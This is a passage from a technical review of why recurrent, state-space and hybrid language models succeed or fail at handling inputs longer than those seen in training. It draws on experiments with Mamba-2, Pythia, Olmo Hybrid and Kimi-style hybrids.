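How well a model extrapolated also depended on details unrelated to length. In one test, the model had to find a number hidden in filler text. At 4K, Mamba-2 never found it when the filler was essays, but found it 57% to 80% of the time when the filler was one repeated sentence. The hybrid still found it in essays 26% to 59% of the time, although at 1K it had done much worse than Mamba-2. At twice its listed training length, RecurrentGemma found nearly every number in the second half of the document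 and none in the first 40%. An attention window covering only the second half would produce the same result, so recurrence may not have contributed to RecurrentGemma's successes.

### Hidden states that training never reached

Mamba had perfect recall at a million tokens on Gu and Dao's small task, yet a much larger Mamba-2 failed on text at 4,000. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose the "unexplored states hypothesis", that recurrent models fail on long inputs because they reach kinds of hidden state that never occurred in training. Training starts every sequence from a hidden state of zero and stops after a fixed number of tokens, so the model only learns to predict from states it can reach in that many tokens. In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million weights, the spread of the state's entries was almost twice as large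 at position 8,192 as at 2,048, the training length.

Whether a state-space model fails on long inputs depends partly on its size and how it was trained. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million weights, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, extrapolated well until it had trained on more than about 150 tokens per weight, then got worse on long inputs. Larger models also needed longer training sequences to extrapolate. Both results fit the idea that a model with enough capacity and training overfits to the states it has seen.

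To find out which tokens cause the trouble, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared a model's prediction from the whole text with its prediction when the first t tokens are missing:

EffRem(t) = TV( q(· | x₀, …, x_T), q(· | xₜ, …, x_T) )

Here q is the model's predicted distribution for the next token and TV is the total variation distance. In ordinary text, tokens from thousands of positions back should barely matter, so the value should be near 0 for small t. For a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion weights, on inputs four times its training length, the value was high, which means that how the model processed recent text depended heavily on the opening tokens.

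The repair is to start some training sequences from a hidden state other than zero. In an affine recurrence, this adds just one term to each later state, the starting state multiplied by all the matrices since. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training the published Mamba-2 models for 100 steps, about 0.02% of their pretraining, with four kinds of starting state:

- **Random noise** helped the model with 370 million weights slightly, and didn't help those with 780 million or 1.3 billion.
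- **Noise with the mean and variance of real final states** greatly helped the two smaller models but not the largest.
- **The final state of an unrelated text** let all three predict text well up to 32,000 tokens.
- **The final state of the previous chunk of the same text** worked about equally well.

Training therefore doesn't require long texts if the starting states resemble the ones that long texts produce. With 500 training steps, models trained on 2,000-token texts could handle 128,000 tokens.

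A model could also predict long texts well by forgetting everything older than its training length. To rule this out, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu hid a five-digit number in a long text and asked the model for it at the end. After fine-tuning on texts of 2,048 tokens with the second kind of noise, the model with 780 million weights found the number every time in texts of up to 256,000 tokens. Copying improved less. A small Mamba-2 model trained on strings of 50 to 100 tokens copied 27% of the tokens correctly in strings of 300, and 47% when its training used final states from other sequences.

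Huang's scores for Mamba-2 may therefore reflect how that model was trained more than what its architecture can do. It's less clear that the same repair would work for exact state tracking, which Buitrago Ruiz and Gu didn't test. In text, a model can let old information fade, and the errors fade with it. In exact state tracking, training on drifted states can adapt the output layer to them, but Chung and colleagues proved that an affine update can't remove an error in a direction that separates the true states.

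*Mamba Modulation* (2025) instead attributes Mamba's limited extrapolation to the eigenvalues of its matrices, which determine how the hidden state behaves on very long inputs. The two accounts are compatible, since the eigenvalues affect which states occur late in a text and training affects whether the model can use them.

### Moving the memory outside the model

Better starting states can't enlarge the hidden state. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2026) extends the counting argument about copying to every task whose number of likely answers keeps growing with problem size. A model with fixed memory must eventually fail at such a task, even if it can write out its reasoning at any length or call an external tool once. Repeated tool calls remove this limit because the tool can serve as the model's memory.

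Their addition experiment shows why. The model controls two pointers, one for each number. To add 123 and 45, it reads 3 and 5, notes the digit 8 and a carry of 0, moves both pointers left, reads 2 and 4, and so on. However long the numbers are, it only has to track two digits, a carry and its place in the procedure. Mamba and an LSTM, trained on numbers of up to five digits, added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Transformers trained on the same transcripts failed on longer numbers. Without repeated tool calls, there was little or no length extrapolation.

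Malach and colleagues then fine-tuned two language models, Mamba and the transformer Pythia. Both have 1.4 billion weights and were pretrained on the Pile, a public text collection. The task was to repair an artificial Python program in which one file uses a variable that the main file never passes on. The repair has to pass the variable through every chain of functions between the two files. The models trained on about 100,000 transcripts from each of three agents, with programs of at most 16 functions. The first agent printed all the files and then wrote all the edits at once. The second ran the program, repaired up to three files and repeated this until the errors stopped. The third was a larger language model working as a coding agent.

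When both models imitated the larger language model, Pythia did better than Mamba on small programs, with a success rate above 90%. On programs larger than any in training, Mamba stayed much more accurate than Pythia if it had learned from either of the agents that worked in small steps, but it failed if it had learned from the transcripts with all the edits at once. Whether the same pretrained model extrapolated therefore depended on how the transcripts divided up the work. Similarly, Ebrahimi and colleagues' LSTM extrapolated with running answers but not with steps written afterwards.

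The models were pretrained on the same text, which makes this a better comparison than most, but Pythia's position encoding may again be a cause of the difference. The larger programs produced transcripts longer than the 8,192 tokens used in fine-tuning. Malach and colleagues tried rescaling Pythia's positions, with mixed results, and reported the better score in each case. A hybrid of Mamba and attention layers did about as well as pure Mamba on addition, so adding attention doesn't by itself prevent extrapolation. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, whose solution doubles in length with each extra disc, remained hard even with tools. The best of ten Mamba runs trained on up to eight discs solved 49% of puzzles with twelve.

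### How pretrained transformers track permutations

The biases a transformer acquires from pretraining on text can change the method it learns for a new task. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, fine-tuned Pythia and GPT-2 models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects, with a running answer at every step. Each model learned one of two parallel methods, and they found no sign that any model updated the state one permutation at a time.

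The first is the parallel shortcut that combines permutations pairwise, layer by layer. The second starts by computing the parity of the running product, which is odd if the product can be made from an odd number of swaps. Some attention heads in the early layers attend to the odd permutations, which is enough to work out the parity. Later layers narrow down the remaining possibilities in a tree-like way.

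To tell the methods apart, Li and colleagues took two sequences that differed only in their first permutation. They ran the model on the second sequence but replaced its activations at one layer, from the first position up to position t, with those from the first sequence. If the model then gave the first sequence's answer, the copied activations carried the information that determines it. In models that used the first method, the number of positions that had to be replaced grew exponentially with layer depth, as expected if the model combines permutations in pairs. Models that used the parity method also had a range of middle layers where the replacement restored some information about the answer, but not its parity.

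Accuracy with both methods was nearly perfect up to roughly the training length, then dropped steeply. Models that used only pairwise combination usually stayed accurate on longer sequences. A lack of layers doesn't explain the drop, since the 12 layers of the main Pythia model could in principle handle thousands of permutations.

Size had little effect on which method a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn pairwise combination, while Pythia models with random starting weights tended to learn the parity method. About half of the GPT-2 models learned each method, with or without pretraining. Even the order of the training examples could change which method a model learned.

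Li and colleagues could also control which method a model learned. When they first trained new models to predict the next token in artificial documents where certain permutations tended to appear together, all of the models later learned pairwise combination. Documents of random permutations had no such effect. Even pretrained Pythia models learned the parity method after a first round of training on parity. What a model learned earlier is therefore part of its bias on the next task, as Vafa and colleagues' definition assumes. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use either method to follow a situation described in words.

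### Hybrids in current open models

Several of the largest open models now mix recurrence with attention. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion weights Moonshot released in July 2026. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which is recurrent despite its name, and 24 use attention over the whole input. The model has no position encodings. In November's K3.1 Pro, those 24 layers instead select up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also lists GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Nemotron-3-Ultra as hybrids.

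Controlled comparisons are needed to show what the recurrent layers contribute, since these releases show only what developers chose to build. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained an earlier model of the same design, with 48 billion weights, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. They compared it with a full-attention model trained with the same recipe. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were 47.2 for full attention, 47.9 for a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet and 51.0 for the hybrid with KDA. On this test, switching from Gated DeltaNet to KDA made more difference than switching from full attention to the Gated DeltaNet hybrid.

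The most thoroughly documented comparison is by Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*. They took Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion weights, and replaced three quarters of its layers with Gated DeltaNet. The replaced layers had used attention over a limited window. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after 49% fewer training tokens. Both models then had further training on long documents, with these results on RULER:

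| Model | Treatment of positions | 4K | 16K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Rotary, rescaled | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | Rotary, rescaled | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | Rotary removed after most of the training | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

Merrill and colleagues report that their hybrid model gains 14.1 points over Olmo 3 at 64K. When both models treat positions the same way, the hybrid architecture accounts for a gain of 6.0 points. The other 8.1 points come from removing rotary positions, which they did only in the hybrid. They suggest that this suits hybrids because the recurrent layers already convey token order, but without a version of Olmo 3 that also had its rotary positions removed, we can't tell how much of the 8.1 points depends on recurrence.

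They also trained transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion weights, on identical data. To the results they fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. With the exponents fixed at the same values for all architectures, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, so the hybrid needed less data to reach a given loss. This is careful evidence about learning from text, but the loss is measured on text like the training data, which says little about extrapolation.

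The same paper's small experiments come closer. One task combines state tracking with recall. Five variables hold positions in a list of bits, a series of commands swaps the variables, and the model has to look up the bit that one of them points to. A hybrid was still essentially perfect after 128 swaps, while the transformer and the purely recurrent model both got worse as the task grew. A hybrid without negative eigenvalues scored 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 all leave out negative eigenvalues. Their recurrent layers therefore lack the sign flips that helped here.

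### When one kind of layer learns first

Merrill and colleagues argue that designers should make architectures as expressive as efficient training allows and worry less about inductive bias. They expect training to then find a suitable solution. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids* (Phan, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) provides a small counterexample.

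An LSTM trained to add numbers modulo 10 on sequences of length up to 25 was still perfectly accurate at length 100. Five hybrids, trained the same way, combined the LSTM with attention layers in different ways. All five were at least 99% accurate at length 25, but their accuracy was between 11% and 73% at length 30 and about 10% at length 40, which is no better than guessing. In some of the designs, the attention layers could have passed the LSTM's answer along unchanged. The hybrids instead learned a shortcut through attention that worked only at the training lengths.

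The full task needed attention because it also required recalling the number that had followed a given key. The LSTM alone recalled this number only 83% of the time at length 25, and less often on longer sequences. Phan and colleagues therefore switched the attention layers off for the first 1,500 rounds of training, then trained everything together. These hybrids got both answers right more than 90% of the time at three times the training length. The architecture and data were unchanged, so the improvement came from the order of training. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026) cites this as evidence that attention can compete with recurrent learning.

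Shen and colleagues found the reverse on a retrieval task, where recurrence interfered with attention. Their small hybrids, with two recurrent KDA layers and two attention layers, had to repeat five digits after a gap of either 64 or 8,192 blank tokens. To measure a layer's contribution, they replaced its output at the last position with its output for an input containing a different digit, and recorded how much the model's preference for the correct digit fell.

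In ordinary training, the KDA layers took over retrieval. When Shen and colleagues froze the KDA layers' weights partway through, the attention layers quickly began to learn retrieval, and their gradients grew to about ten times the usual size. This is because gradient descent changes weights in response to errors, so once one layer has removed most of the retrieval errors, the other layers receive little signal to learn the same skill. If the freeze began early enough, the attention layers kept their lead in retrieval even after the KDA layers could learn again.

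Attention also contributed more as the share of long gaps in the data rose. KDA's forget gates start at low values, which favours short distances, and most patterns in text are short. Shen and colleagues therefore froze the recurrent layers early in pretraining, in language models with 180 million to 1 billion weights. This lowered the loss and improved retrieval over a range of lengths. Nobody has published the same test on a hybrid the size of Kimi K3.

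### Initial weights against architecture

The repairs by Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, the effect of pretraining on Pythia and the delayed training of attention all changed how a model extrapolates without changing its architecture. These results support the claim by Bencomo and colleagues that initial weights can matter more than architecture. Another of their experiments illustrates both this claim and its limits. Networks had to tell apart 20 handwritten characters after seeing five examples of each. Starting from random weights, a convolutional network reached 74% accuracy, a transformer 12% and an LSTM 8%. Starting from weights learned on other alphabets, the convolutional network reached 95%, the transformer 90% and the LSTM 26%. The transformer nearly matched the convolutional network, but the LSTM remained far behind.

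The gap between the convolutional network and the transformer widened again when the practice alphabets were less like the test. After practice on ancient alphabets only, the convolutional network still scored 90%, but the transformer fell to 55%. Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture matters most when a network has to go well beyond its practice tasks, the case relevant to extrapolation. However, some of the figures need checking. The transformer's accuracy after practice on five European alphabets was the same to three decimal places as after practice on all 30, which would be surprising if the networks had trained on different data.

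The impossibility proofs provide a stronger reply. Mamba cannot compute parity at every length with any weights, so changing its initial weights cannot help. When an architecture can represent a rule, though, the initial weights can determine whether training finds it, as they did for Shakerinava and colleagues' two-layer models.

### When data, size and training differ together

Most released models differ in architecture, data, size and training length all at once, so comparing different pairs can lead to opposite conclusions about architecture. In Huang's results at 2K, the three models with the same size and data score within seven points of each other. RecurrentGemma scores 72% and the matched transformer 37%, which would suggest that recurrence doubles accuracy, but Sheared-LLaMA scores 70% and Mamba-2 33%, which would suggest the opposite. At that length, differences in training mattered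 more than differences in architecture.

Even the better comparisons leave some variables uncontrolled. Olmo Hybrid, for example, differs from Olmo 3 in its batch size and some of its later training data as well as its layers. Pretraining is also so expensive that large comparisons usually rest on one run per architecture. Small models that differ only in their random seed can learn different rules, and one run per architecture can't show whether large models do too.

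Even an uncontrolled comparison of architectures is usually impossible for closed models, because their developers rarely publish the layer types, training data or training sequence lengths. Outsiders can measure how accuracy changes with input length, but if a closed model does well on a very long input, they can't tell whether the reason is recurrence, attention, training on inputs of that length or the use of a hidden tool. Most methods that could separate these explanations, such as freezing layers, replacing activations and restarting training from different hidden states, require access to the weights.
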